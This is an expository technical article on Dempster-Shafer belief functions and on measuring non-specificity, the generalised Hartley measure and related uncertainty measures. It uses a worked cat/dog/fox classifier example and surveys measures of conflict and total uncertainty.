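# Non-specificity and Hartley-type measures in Dempster-Shafer theory, and their use for scoring classifier outputs

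## Belief functions and credal sets as ways to state a prediction

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for stating beliefs about an uncertain outcome. It generalises probability theory by letting a forecaster assign belief to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members, rather than only to single outcomes. For example, someone who is fairly sure that a photograph shows a cat or a dog, but has no view on which, can assign belief to the pair. Non-specificity measures how much belief a forecast leaves undivided, by averaging the logarithms of the sizes of the sets. Engineers use the theory to merge readings from several sensors and to diagnose faults, and machine-learning researchers have begun to build classifiers (programs that sort inputs into classes) whose outputs assign belief in this way.

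### Two coins and one probability

The philosopher Nicholas Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, uses an example to show what is lost when beliefs must be stated as probabilities. Max has no evidence about whether a coin is fair. If he must give a probability of heads, he may reason that nothing favours either side and choose 0.5. A laboratory then examines the coin and reports that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5. Max's probability stays the same, although he has gone from knowing nothing about the coin to knowing as much as anyone could about the next toss. Starting with another number, such as 0.3, would not avoid the problem, because the laboratory might then have found that the chance of heads was 0.3.

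A probability vector, with one number per class summing to one, does not show why a classifier is uncertain. An even split between cat and dog may come from thousands of training images in which the two look alike, or from an input unlike anything in the training data.

Dempster-Shafer theory gives the two coins different descriptions. Take a finite set X of outcomes, exactly one of which is true; for a classifier, X is the list of classes. A *mass function* m gives every subset A of X a weight m(A) between 0 and 1, subject to two conditions:

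m(∅) = 0 and Σ m(A) = 1, where the sum runs over all subsets A of X.

The mass m(A) is the share of belief that the true outcome lies in A, without specifying which member of A it is. Sets with positive mass are called *focal sets*. For the coin from the laboratory, {heads} and {tails} each have mass 0.5. For the coin that nobody has examined, {heads, tails} has mass 1 and every other set has mass 0.

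A mass function can represent partial ignorance. Smith discusses the economist Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The natural mass function puts 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, without dividing the 2/3 between the two colors. If every focal set has only one member, the mass function is an ordinary probability distribution, so probability theory is a special case.

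Belief functions can require masses for many sets, since three classes have seven non-empty subsets and ten classes have 1,023. Smith replies that evidence rarely calls for more than a handful of nonzero masses. This answer is fair for a person weighing evidence by hand but weaker for a neural network, which has to produce its masses automatically. The classifier in *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (2026) can assign masses to just the single classes and a selection of larger sets.

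### Belief and plausibility

Two sums turn the masses into statements about any set A:

Bel(A) = Σ m(B) over all B contained in A

Pl(A) = Σ m(B) over all B that overlap A

The *belief* in A, Bel(A), is the total mass on subsets of A, and the *plausibility* of A, Pl(A), is the total mass on sets that overlap A. Mass on {cat, dog} counts in full towards belief in "cat or dog" and towards the plausibility of cat, but adds nothing to belief in cat. Each function determines the other, because Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

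A prediction about three animals will serve as the standing example. A classifier has the classes cat, dog and fox, and for one photograph it outputs

m({cat}) = 0.5, m({cat, dog}) = 0.3, m({cat, dog, fox}) = 0.2.

The mass is 0.5 on {cat}, 0.3 on {cat, dog}, which excludes only fox, and 0.2 on {cat, dog, fox}, which excludes nothing. Only the mass on {cat} is committed to cat alone, so Bel(cat) = 0.5. All three focal sets contain cat, so Pl(cat) = 1. No focal set lies inside {dog}, so Bel(dog) = 0, but two contain dog, so Pl(dog) = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. For fox, the belief is 0 and the plausibility is 0.2. The same method applies to pairs, so Bel({cat, dog}) = 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

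A belief of zero in dog means only that none of the evidence points to dog in particular, whereas a probability of zero would mean certainty that the animal is not a dog. The evidence against dog is a separate quantity, Bel({cat, fox}) = 0.5. Beliefs in the single classes therefore need not add up to one, and here they add up to 0.5.

A prediction with mass 1 on the full set X is the *vacuous prediction*, which expresses complete ignorance. Every proper subset of X then has belief 0, and every non-empty subset has plausibility 1. In *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, Smets (2000) argues that ignorance must take this form. Suppose three sheets of paper carry the propositions A, B and C. You know that exactly one is true, but you cannot read any of them. By symmetry, you have the same belief α in each. You also have no reason to believe "A or B" more or less than C, so your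 belief in "A or B" is α as well. But belief in "A or B" is at least the sum of the separate beliefs, 2α, so α must be 0. No probability distribution can satisfy these equalities, because the probabilities of A, B and C must sum to one.

### The credal set and the pignistic probabilities

A forecaster who cannot settle on one probability distribution can also state a prediction as the set of all distributions they consider possible. A *credal set* is a closed convex set of this kind. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and closed means that the set includes its boundary. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member assigns to it, and the *upper probability* is the largest.

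Every belief function has a credal set, which contains all the probability distributions obtained by dividing the mass of each focal set among its members in any proportions. As Smith notes, this is the same as the set of all distributions P with P(A) ≥ Bel(A) for all A. Lower probability then equals belief, and upper probability equals plausibility. The credal set for the fair coin is a single distribution, while the one for the unexamined coin contains every distribution, from certain heads to certain tails.

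In the animal example, the 0.5 must stay on cat, the 0.3 may go to cat or dog, and the 0.2 may go anywhere. With probabilities listed in the order cat, dog, fox, the credal set is a four-sided region with corners (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.8, 0, 0.2).

Credal sets are more general than belief functions, since many credal sets do not come from any belief function. Bronevich and Rozenberg (2021), in *Generalized Hartley Measures on Credal Sets*, accordingly treat belief functions as a special kind of lower probability. Smith agrees that credal sets are more general but objects to their complexity, because Max's ignorance about the coin is about as simple as a state can be, yet expressing it takes infinitely many distributions in a credal set and only one entry in a mass function.

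Sooner or later someone has to act on the forecast, and for that a single distribution is convenient. The *pignistic probability* of an outcome x comes from sharing each set's mass equally among its members:

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / |A| over all A that contain x,

where |A| is the number of members of A. Cat receives 0.5 + 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, or about 0.717. Dog receives 0.3/2 + 0.2/3, about 0.217, and fox gets 0.2/3, about 0.067.

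| Class | Belief (lower probability) | Plausibility (upper probability) | Pignistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 1 | 0.717 |
| dog | 0 | 0.5 | 0.217 |
| fox | 0 | 0.2 | 0.067 |

Smets named the pignistic distribution after the Latin *pignus*, a bet. In his account, people hold beliefs at one level, represented by belief functions, and bet at another, where they need probabilities. The pignistic distribution belongs to the betting level and does not replace the masses. *Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* describes it as the centre of mass of the credal set, which is correct if that means an average of corners. Each of the six orderings of the three classes gives a corner, found by assigning each focal set's mass to whichever of its members comes first. The pignistic distribution is the average of these six results. The centroid by area is a different point, which assigns about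 0.092 to fox.

Equal sharing is also a choice, and the survey *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory* (Pellegrini and Brunelli, 2026) lists an alternative that rescales the plausibilities to sum to one. For the photograph, this gives 0.588, 0.294 and 0.118. Cat still has the highest value, but by a much smaller margin than under equal sharing.

### Entropy and the two kinds of uncertainty

The standard measure of uncertainty for a single probability distribution p is *Shannon entropy*,

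S(p) = −Σ p(x) log2 p(x),

in units of bits, with outcomes of probability zero contributing nothing. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely: 1 bit for a fair coin, about 1.585 bits for three equal classes. The formula is less arbitrary than it looks. Bronevich and Rozenberg list the properties that pin it down. Certainty scores zero, and neither renaming the outcomes nor adding impossible ones changes the score. The uncertainty of a pair of variables equals that of one plus the average remaining uncertainty of the other, and it never exceeds the sum of the two taken separately. Only Shannon's formula has all these properties, up to the choice of unit.

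The pignistic distribution of the animal example has an entropy of about 1.08 bits. The two coins both have the pignistic distribution (0.5, 0.5), so both have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and converting the masses to a single distribution removes the difference between Max's beliefs before and after the laboratory report.

Machine-learning researchers call that the difference between *aleatoric* and *epistemic* uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome and epistemic uncertainty from lack of knowledge, so more data could reduce only the epistemic kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but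 could answer the question about the word with a dictionary.

The kind of uncertainty matters when a system can decline to answer, or can ask for more data where data would help. It may not matter if the classifier must answer now, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge that Bayesians often make this point in defence of plain probabilities. Ordinary networks give poor guidance on when to decline or ask for more data. For example, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show an image classifier that wrongly labelled a test photograph "stone wall" with 87.63% certainty.

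Mass on larger sets can represent epistemic uncertainty and the split among single classes can represent aleatoric uncertainty, as with the coins, but the definitions don't require this. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar link when it uses the size of the credal set to measure the uncertainty that comes from lack of evidence. However, a badly trained network can split its mass evenly between {cat} and {dog} because it hasn't learned to tell them apart. The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner sees one feature and separate cleanly when it sees two. The uncertainty caused by the overlap is aleatoric if the features are fixed, but epistemic if a new one can be added.

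### Evidence or bounds

The mathematics of belief functions came out of a dispute in statistics over R. A. Fisher's "fiducial" argument, a way of deriving probabilities for an unknown parameter without assuming a prior distribution. Fisher was still defending the argument in the 1950s, and in 1957 he suggested that intervals might suit discrete data better than single numbers. Arthur Dempster developed the idea in a series of articles. *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (Dempster, 1967) starts from an ordinary probability measure on one space and a mapping that sends each of its points to several possible outcomes in another. This assigns probability to sets of outcomes, so events get upper and lower probabilities. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) gives the example of a communication link that works with probability 0.9. If it works, the message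 narrows the answer to two options. The set of those two options gets mass 0.9. A broken link conveys no information, so the other 0.1 goes to the full set of options.

Glenn Shafer took Dempster's course as a doctoral student in 1971 and spent the following summer studying Dempster's articles. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40* (2016), Shafer recalls that his interest soon moved from the statistical methods to the calculus of belief they contained. In his dissertation he renamed Dempster's lower probabilities "degrees of belief", and he published his book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* in 1976. The label "Dempster-Shafer" came later, and Smets thought it was harmful because it hides the differences between several models that use the same mathematical object.

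The two readings differ mainly in what the numbers mean. On the *bounds* reading, there is a true probability that the forecaster does not know, and belief and plausibility are limits on it. On the *evidence* reading, m(A) is the degree to which a body of evidence supports A, and there need be no true probability behind it. Shafer has always held the evidence reading. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992), he complains that people kept thinking of bounds even though he chose the name "belief function" to prevent this. He argues in part that we know bounds less often than it seems, because a sample from a population yields estimates and confidence intervals, which do not guarantee that the true distribution lies in some definite family.

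Smets uses a murder case to show how the readings differ. A witness whom you consider 70% reliable testifies that the killer is a man. If you also thought men and women equally likely beforehand, a probability calculation gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The belief-function analysis puts 0.7 on {man} and leaves 0.3 on {man, woman} without dividing it between them. Someone who reads this as bounds will place the true probability between 0.7 and 1, and will accept 0.85 as a possible value. Smets replies that the extra 0.15 would be justified only if the killer had been picked at random from a population that was half male, and killers are not picked that way.

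The two readings also give different answers when new information arrives. Suppose someone establishes that the animal in the photograph is not a cat. The evidence reading uses Dempster's rule of combination, which multiplies the masses from two sources, gives each product to the intersection of the two sets, discards any mass on the empty set and rescales the rest. The 0.5 on {cat} is discarded, the 0.3 on {cat, dog} moves to {dog}, and the 0.2 on {cat, dog, fox} moves to {dog, fox}. After rescaling, dog has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1, which favours dog fairly strongly. The bounds reading applies ordinary conditional probability to every distribution in the credal set that leaves some chance of another animal. The corner (0.8, 0, 0.2) then gives dog a probability of 0, and the corner (0.5, 0.5, 0) gives it 1, so the bounds on dog are 0 and 1 and favour neither dog nor fox.

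Pellegrini and Brunelli collected 65 uncertainty measures for belief functions and concluded that the right measure may also depend on how the belief function is interpreted, which the inventors of the measures hardly ever state. One common requirement is monotonicity, which means that a measure must never fall when the credal set grows. This is hard to dispute if the set holds candidates for a true probability. Critics object that monotonicity fits poorly with Dempster's rule, but that rule makes sense only when the belief function is interpreted as evidence.

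## From the Hartley measure to non-specificity

A forecaster sometimes knows only that the true outcome lies in some set A, so that A carries all the mass. Ralph Hartley, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a measure of uncertainty for this case in 1928:

H(A) = log2 |A|.

Here A is the smallest set that the forecaster is certain contains the truth (Harmanec, 1999, *Measures of Uncertainty and Information*). Hartley was studying telegraph and telephone lines, and he wanted a quantity based on "physical as contrasted with psychological considerations" (quoted in Colacito, 2014, *The Measure of Information*). An alphabet of s symbols allows s^k messages of k symbols, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is k × log2 s. A message twice as long therefore carries twice as much information, whatever it means to its reader.

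In bits, the *Hartley measure* is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the true outcome. Finding one class among eight takes three questions, because each answer can halve the list. For three classes the measure is log2 3, about 1.585, which is approximately the number of questions needed per choice when many choices are identified together. For example, 100 separate three-way choices have 3^100 combinations, and 159 questions are enough to tell them apart, or 1.59 per choice.

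### Why the measure is a logarithm

Bronevich and Rozenberg list four requirements for a measure of this kind:

- H(A) is 0 if A has one member, and positive otherwise.
- If B contains A, then H(B) is at least H(A).
- Renaming the members of A does not change H(A).
- H(A × B) = H(A) + H(B), where A × B is the set of all pairs with one member from A and one from B.

Many functions meet the first three requirements, including |A| − 1, the number of wrong candidates, but far fewer meet the fourth. If there are three candidates for an animal and four for the city where it lives, with no connection between the two, there are twelve possible pairs. Counting wrong candidates gives 2 for the animal and 3 for the city, but 11 for the pair instead of 5. Taking log2 of the number of candidates gives 1.585 + 2 = 3.585, which is log2 12.

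The mathematician Alfréd Rényi showed that only a logarithm will do, and the proof is short. Since names don't matter, H depends only on the number of members, and we can write it as h(n). The fourth requirement becomes h(rs) = h(r) + h(s), and applying it repeatedly gives h(n^k) = k × h(n). Now compare n^k with the powers of two. For every k there is a whole number j such that

2^j ≤ n^k < 2^(j+1).

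Because h never falls as sets grow, j × h(2) ≤ k × h(n) ≤ (j+1) × h(2). Dividing by k × h(2) puts the ratio h(n)/h(2) between j/k and (j+1)/k. Taking base-2 logarithms of 2^j ≤ n^k ≤ 2^(j+1) and dividing by k puts log2 n between the same two numbers. For example, with n = 3 and k = 10, 3^10 = 59,049 lies between 2^15 and 2^16, so both quantities lie between 1.5 and 1.6. The two quantities differ by at most 1/k, and k can be as large as we like, so h(n) = h(2) × log2 n. Setting h(2) = 1 makes the unit the bit.

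The second and fourth requirements together imply *subadditivity*, which means that the uncertainty about a pair never exceeds the sum of the uncertainties about its parts. Suppose two photographs each show a cat, a dog or a fox, and we know that both show the same animal. Only three of the nine pairs remain possible, so the uncertainty about the pair is 1.585 bits. This is the same as the uncertainty about each photograph separately, and so half their sum. Treating the photographs separately ignores the knowledge that they show the same animal.

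### From one set to a mass function

The running example has three focal sets, with mass 0.5 on {cat}, 0.3 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on {cat, dog, fox}, so a single logarithm cannot describe it. Higashi and Klir took the first step towards a general formula in 1983, working with *possibility distributions*. These give each outcome a degree between 0 and 1, with at least one outcome at 1, and the possibility of a set is the largest degree among its members. Such a distribution is equivalent to a mass function whose focal sets are nested, each inside the next, and each outcome's degree is its plausibility. The example's focal sets are nested, so cat has degree 1, dog 0.5 and fox 0.2.

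Higashi and Klir's measure looks at which outcomes reach a given threshold. All three animals reach any threshold up to 0.2, cat and dog reach those between 0.2 and 0.5, and above 0.5 only cat is left. Averaging the Hartley measure of the surviving set over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

0.2 × log2 3 + 0.3 × log2 2 + 0.5 × log2 1 ≈ 0.617 bits.

The stretches of threshold have lengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are exactly the masses of the three sets. Dubois and Prade (1985) saw that the masses could do the weighting directly, whether or not the sets are nested. Their formula is the *non-specificity* of a mass function, also known as the generalised Hartley measure:

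GH(m) = Σ m(A) log2 |A|, where the sum runs over all focal sets A.

GH is an expected Hartley measure. It is the average number of bits needed to narrow a focal set to a single outcome, when the set is drawn at random with the masses as probabilities. Klir (1999), in *Uncertainty and Information Measures for Imprecise Probabilities*, considers this the most natural way to combine the sets' Hartley measures, since the masses already sum to one.

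The general formula also applies to Ellsberg's urn, which no possibility distribution describes because the sets {red} and {black, yellow} do not overlap. GH for the urn is 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1, or about 0.667 bits. For Max's coin, GH is 1 bit before the laboratory report and 0 after it, while the entropy does not change.

### Range and basic behaviour

GH averages numbers between 0 and log2 |X|, so it lies in that range too. It equals log2 |X| only for the vacuous prediction, and 0 exactly when every focal set has a single member. Every ordinary probability distribution therefore scores 0, whether it puts all its mass on one class or spreads it evenly over a thousand. A list of properties in Klir's overview wrongly limits the zero score to forecasts that put all mass on one outcome, but a later section correctly extends it to all probability distributions.

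The maximum grows with the number of classes, from about 1.58 bits for three to 3.32 for ten and 9.97 for a thousand, so comparing values across label sets of different sizes requires a common scale. Bronevich and Lepskiy (2007), in *Measuring Uncertainty with Imprecision Indices*, divide by the maximum, which turns the photograph's 0.617 bits into 0.39.

Additivity and subadditivity carry over from sets to mass functions. When the photograph is combined with an unrelated, unexamined coin, each focal set doubles in size, so GH rises by the coin's 1 bit, to 1.617. Klir gives an example with linked parts, which can be restated using two unexamined coins. The evidence gives mass 0.5 to "both land the same way" and 0.5 to "they land differently". Each of these sets contains two of the four possible results, so GH is 1 bit for the pair, compared with a total of 2 bits for the coins taken separately.

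GH is also linear in the masses, which makes it practical to apply the *principle of maximum uncertainty*. Under this principle, which Harmanec describes, a forecaster with incomplete information chooses the most uncertain description that fits that information. Suppose an expert says only that the belief in "cat or dog" is 0.8. Many mass functions agree with this, and the one with the largest GH puts 0.8 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on all three animals, for about 1.117 bits. It adds nothing to the expert's statement. With many such constraints, finding the maximum is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

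### What makes the formula unique

Averaging is a natural way to extend Hartley's measure, but not the only one. Additivity and subadditivity alone don't exclude the others, so a uniqueness theorem needs stronger assumptions. Aczél showed this for ordinary probability distributions in *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (1984). There, any measure that is symmetric, additive, subadditive and unchanged by adding impossible outcomes must be a mixture of Shannon entropy and Hartley's measure, the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. These conditions don't single out one measure, because Shannon's and Hartley's both satisfy them.

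Klir and Mariano proved in *On the uniqueness of possibilistic measure of uncertainty and information* (1987) that Higashi and Klir's measure is the only one for possibility distributions that satisfies a set of axioms. They modelled all but one of these axioms on those for entropy, and did not prove that every axiom was necessary.

In *Uniqueness of information measure in the theory of evidence* (1987), Ramer showed that, for mass functions, symmetry, additivity and subadditivity determine the measure "in essence", and that a complete characterisation also needs either a continuity assumption or a *branching* axiom. Symmetry here means that swapping the masses of any two sets of the same size leaves the measure unchanged, so only the sizes of the sets can matter, along with their masses. This is stronger than invariance under renaming the elements. With four animals, half the mass on {cat,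 dog} and half on {fox, owl} must score the same as half on {cat, dog} and half on {cat, fox}, although the sets overlap only in the second case.

The branching axiom splits a score into contributions from the focal sets. It requires the score to equal the sum of two others, one taken after shrinking a single focal set to one member, and the other after restoring that set and shrinking all the others instead. For the photograph, shrinking {cat, dog, fox} leaves 0.3 bits, shrinking {cat, dog} leaves 0.317, and the sum is 0.617. This axiom also rules out Shannon entropy. In an ordinary probability distribution every focal set already has one member, so shrinking changes nothing. The score must then equal twice itself, which makes it zero, whereas Shannon entropy is positive unless one outcome is certain.

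Bronevich and Klir (2010), in *Measures of uncertainty for imprecise probabilities*, make the same choice explicitly. Their axioms, which Bronevich and Rozenberg restate, concern a measure of total uncertainty that splits into conflict and non-specificity. The total must not depend on how outcomes are named or on whether impossible outcomes are included. It must not rise when outcomes are merged or fall when the credal set grows. It must be subadditive, and it must be additive in two situations. The first is when we add an unrelated question and know only a set of possible answers to it. The second is a two-stage process whose first stage has known probabilities, where the total is the uncertainty of the first stage plus the average uncertainty that remains after it.

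Many measures satisfy all these requirements. They differ in how they score two simple cases, the unexamined coin and the fair coin. The unexamined coin must score at least as high as the fair coin, because its credal set includes the fair distribution. If the two coins score the same, one measure that meets the requirements is upper entropy, the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set. If the fair coin scores zero, GH is the only measure that does, up to the choice of unit.

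The photograph shows why. Suppose each focal set carries a tag, so that the forecast concerns pairs of an animal and a tag: mass 0.5 on {cat} with tag 1, 0.3 on {cat, dog} with tag 2, and 0.2 on all three animals with tag 3. The tags follow the ordinary distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The axioms allow only multiples of Shannon entropy on ordinary distributions, and the fair coin scores zero, so the tags also score zero. The two-stage rule then gives the tagged forecast the mass-weighted average of the three Hartley measures, 0.617 bits. Removing the tags merges outcomes, which cannot raise the score. It cannot lower the score either, because by subadditivity the tagged score is at most the untagged score plus the tags' score of zero. The original forecast must therefore score 0.617 bits, and the same argument works for any mass function.

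The theorem thus depends on a decision to count ignorance and leave out chance. Most of the axioms also apply only to the total, so they allow other measures of non-specificity. Bronevich and Rozenberg note that one may instead define conflict as lower entropy and non-specificity as the rest of the total. When the total is upper entropy, that remainder is not subadditive. GH is special because it meets all the axioms on its own.

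### Rival measures

Yager's *specificity* replaces the logarithm with a reciprocal:

S(m) = Σ m(A) / |A|.

It is 1 for any ordinary probability distribution and 1/|X| for the vacuous prediction. Since it rises as forecasts become more specific, George and Pal later used 1 − S(m) as the measure of non-specificity, as Pellegrini and Brunelli record. If we draw a focal set according to the masses and guess one of its members at random, 1 − S(m) is the chance that the guess is wrong, provided the truth lies in that set. For the photograph, S is about 0.717 and the complement 0.283. The pignistic probability of cat is also 0.717, because S always equals the pignistic probability of a class that belongs to every focal set. For forecasts with such a class, Yager's measure adds nothing to a ranking by pignistic probability.

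Another option is to average the set sizes, Σ m(A) |A|. Pellegrini and Brunelli credit this *mean set size* to Dubois and Prade, who proposed it as a measure of imprecision. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) attributes the same formula to Körner and Näther. The mean set size runs from 1 to |X| and is 1.7 for the photograph. *On Inequalities Bounding Imprecision and Nonspecificity Measures of Uncertainty* (Dezert and Tchamova, 2022) proves two inequalities about mean set size and GH. Because the logarithm is concave, GH never exceeds the logarithm of the mean set size, which here is log2 1.7, or about 0.77. A closely related measure sums the gaps between belief and plausibility over the classes.

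Smets instead required a measure of "information content" to add up when Dempster's rule combines two sources that do not conflict. The *commonality* Q(A) is the total mass on sets that contain A. When the sources do not conflict, their commonalities multiply, so the logarithms add. This leads to −Σ log Q(A), summed over all subsets A, which is about 11.3 bits for the photograph. The measure rises with knowledge, starting from 0 for the vacuous prediction. If the full set X has no mass, Q(X) is zero and the sum is infinite, so Harmanec limits the measure to mass functions with some mass on X.

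Later authors disagree about what Smets's formula measures. Manchingal and colleagues list it with the measures of non-specificity, while Pellegrini and Brunelli class it as a measure of conflict and sum only over focal sets, which gives 3.3 bits for the photograph. The formula's value for the vacuous prediction makes it unsuitable as a measure of non-specificity, at least without reversing its sign.

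GH, Yager's complement and mean set size all score precise forecasts lowest and vacuous ones highest, but they can rank the forecasts in between differently. Suppose a classifier with eight classes gives two forecasts, one with all its mass on a pair of classes and the other with 0.6 on a single class and 0.4 on all eight. The three measures do not all rank these forecasts in the same order.

| Measure | Range for n classes | Photograph | All mass on a pair | 0.6 on one class, 0.4 on all eight |
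|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH | 0 to log2 n | 0.617 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Yager's complement, 1 − S | 0 to 1 − 1/n | 0.283 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Mean set size | 1 to n | 1.7 | 2 | 3.8 |

The pair is less specific than the other forecast by Yager's measure but more specific by GH, because the two measures penalize large sets differently. A forecast with mass w on the set of all eight classes and the rest on one class is as specific as the pair at w = 1/7 by mean set size, 1/3 by GH, and 4/7 by Yager's measure. GH and mean set size therefore also disagree when w is between 1/7 and 1/3.

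The gap widens with the number of classes. With a thousand classes, the matching masses are about 0.001 for mean set size, 0.10 for GH and 0.50 for Yager's measure. A tiny mass on the full set dominates mean set size, while a set of a thousand scores only about twice as high as a pair on Yager's measure. GH lies between them. Manchingal and colleagues describe GH as growing with diminishing returns, since going from one candidate to two adds one bit, and so does going from 500 to 1,000.

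### What would justify the logarithm

Monotonicity does not single out the logarithm. Bronevich and Lepskiy study measures that average some function of set size, and they give a sufficient condition for such a measure never to fall when the credal set grows. The condition is that the function is zero for single classes and its derivatives alternate in sign, with the first not negative, the second not positive, and so on. The logarithm meets it, but so do two other functions of set size t: 1 − 1/t, which gives the complement of Yager's specificity measure, and t − 1, which gives mean set size less one. Bronevich and Lepskiy leave subadditivity out of their axioms because they think it concerns a separate kind of uncertainty, incompleteness.

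The condition does exclude some candidate measures. One forecast might put half its mass on {cat} and half on all three animals, while a second puts half on {cat, dog} and half on {cat, fox}. The second forecast's credal set strictly contains the first's, but the average squared set size falls from 5 to 4. GH rises from 0.79 to 1 bit, and Yager's complement rises from 0.33 to 0.5. Mean set size is 2 for both forecasts, so it does not distinguish them.

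Additivity favours the logarithm, by the argument that gave Hartley's formula. If a measure averages a function of set size and must add up over unrelated questions, the function has to be a logarithm. Specificity and mean set size multiply over unrelated questions, so taking the logarithm after averaging would restore additivity, but subadditivity would fail. Suppose two questions have eight possible answers each, and the evidence gives mass 0.5 to one exact pair of answers and 0.5 to all 64 pairs. The logarithm of the mean set size is about 2.17 bits for each question, but 5.02 bits for the pair, which is more than the 4.34 bits for the two questions added together. GH is 1.5 bits for each question and 3 bits for the pair.

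This may not matter much for a classifier. In *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025) collect six axioms for measures of epistemic uncertainty and state that GH satisfies all of them. They add that additivity and subadditivity are less relevant in classification, because the possible outputs are generally not pairs. GH does satisfy the axioms for belief functions, but not for credal sets in general. Bronevich and Rozenberg give a credal set on pairs for which the extended measure is about 0.83 bits jointly and 0 for each part, which violates subadditivity.

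Some label sets do have a product structure, for instance when a system must report both the species and the age of an animal. A batch of photographs also has one, and if the forecasts are unrelated, the non-specificity of the batch is the sum of the individual values. But ranking single forecasts by confidence does not use this additivity, so it is better to choose a measure by how undecided forecasts will be handled. If a specialist has to examine every remaining candidate, mean set size measures the workload. If the system must guess at once, Yager's complement is closer to the chance of error. The logarithm fits a user who can narrow the list with a series of tests, each of which removes about half of the candidates.

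## Non-specificity, conflict and Shannon entropy

GH is zero for every ordinary probability distribution, so it cannot replace Shannon entropy, and entropy cannot measure the non-specificity of belief assigned to a set without being divided among its members. Since the 1980s researchers have tried to build a single measure of both kinds of uncertainty, and they still disagree about how to do it.

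### Yager's split

Yager, in *Entropy and Specificity in a Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1983), separated two ways in which evidence can fail to point to a single outcome. It may name only large sets, which is non-specificity, or it may support sets that exclude each other, which is *conflict*. Yager used the specificity measure S, the average of 1/|A|, for non-specificity. For conflict, he looked at how much mass contradicts each focal set A. That mass lies on sets that do not overlap A, so it equals 1 − Pl(A). The quantity −log2 Pl(A) is 0 when nothing contradicts A, and it grows with the contradicting mass. Its average over the focal sets is

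E(m) = −Σ m(A) log2 Pl(A).

In an ordinary probability distribution, the plausibility of a class is its probability, so E is the Shannon entropy. Yager used natural logarithms, but base 2 gives the result in bits. Three forecasts about a coin show how the measures differ.

| Forecast | Masses | Conflict E | Specificity S | GH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 on {heads} | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0.5 on {heads}, 0.5 on {tails} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
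| Vacuous | 1 on {heads, tails} | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Yager proposed reporting the pair (S, E) and judging evidence by how close it is to (1, 0), the value for certainty. This does not settle whether the fair coin, at (1, 1), is more or less uncertain than the unexamined coin, at (0.5, 0).

E also does not capture some disagreement, because it is 0 whenever every two focal sets overlap. A forecast with mass 1/3 on each of {cat, dog}, {cat, fox} and {dog, fox} has E = 0, although a third of the evidence must be wrong whatever the animal is. For the photograph, E = 0 seems right because all three focal sets contain cat.

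### Seven candidates for a total

A measure of conflict alone does not capture total uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* points out that E and two similar measures, by Höhle and Nguyen, are all 0 for the vacuous prediction. In 1988 Lamata and Moral added E to GH, and Pellegrini and Brunelli count the sum as the first measure of total uncertainty. Lamata and Moral called the sum "lower entropy", a name that now usually means something else.

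Klir and Ramer replaced E in 1990 with a measure they called *discord*:

D(m) = −Σ m(A) log2 [Σ m(B) |A ∩ B| / |B|],

where the outer sum runs over focal sets A and the inner one over focal sets B. Mass on B now counts against A in proportion to the share of B that lies outside A. Discord is 0.585 bits for the three overlapping pairs and 0.270 bits for the photograph.

Klir and Parviz (2013), in *A Note on the Measure of Discord* (first published in 1992), found a mistake in this idea. Suppose one piece of evidence indicates that Joe is between 15 and 17, and another indicates that he is a teenager. The second claim follows from the first, yet discord treats the second as partly in conflict with the first. Klir and Parviz therefore divided the overlap by |A| instead of |B| and called the new measure *strife*. The correction changes little for the photograph, where strife is 0.288 bits.

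Pal, Bezdek and Hemasinha discussed the limitations of both totals and proposed another in *Uncertainty measures for evidential reasoning. II* (1993). Their conflict term is Nguyen's measure, −Σ m(A) log2 m(A), which treats the masses as probabilities of separate outcomes. For the photograph, this term is 1.485 bits, and adding GH gives a total of 2.102 bits.

Another approach uses the Shannon entropies of the distributions in the credal set. The *upper entropy* is the largest of these and the *lower entropy* is the smallest. For the photograph, cat must have a probability of at least 0.5 and fox can have at most 0.2. Entropy grows as a distribution becomes more even, so the distribution with the highest entropy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at 1.485 bits. The credal set also contains (1, 0, 0), so the lower entropy is 0. Pellegrini and Brunelli trace upper entropy to Inuiguchi and colleagues in 1991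 and credit Harmanec and Klir's 1994 article with popularizing it. In 1993, Maeda and Ichihashi added GH to upper entropy, which gives 2.102 bits for the photograph. Pal and colleagues' measure gives the same total only because each of the photograph's three masses can be assigned to a different class.

Yong Deng's 2016 measure, *Deng entropy*, changes the formula of Pal and colleagues by replacing the size of a set with the number of its non-empty subsets:

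−Σ m(A) log2 [m(A) / (2^|A| − 1)].

A set of two classes thus counts as three possibilities and a set of ten as 1,023, so large sets weigh much more heavily than in GH.

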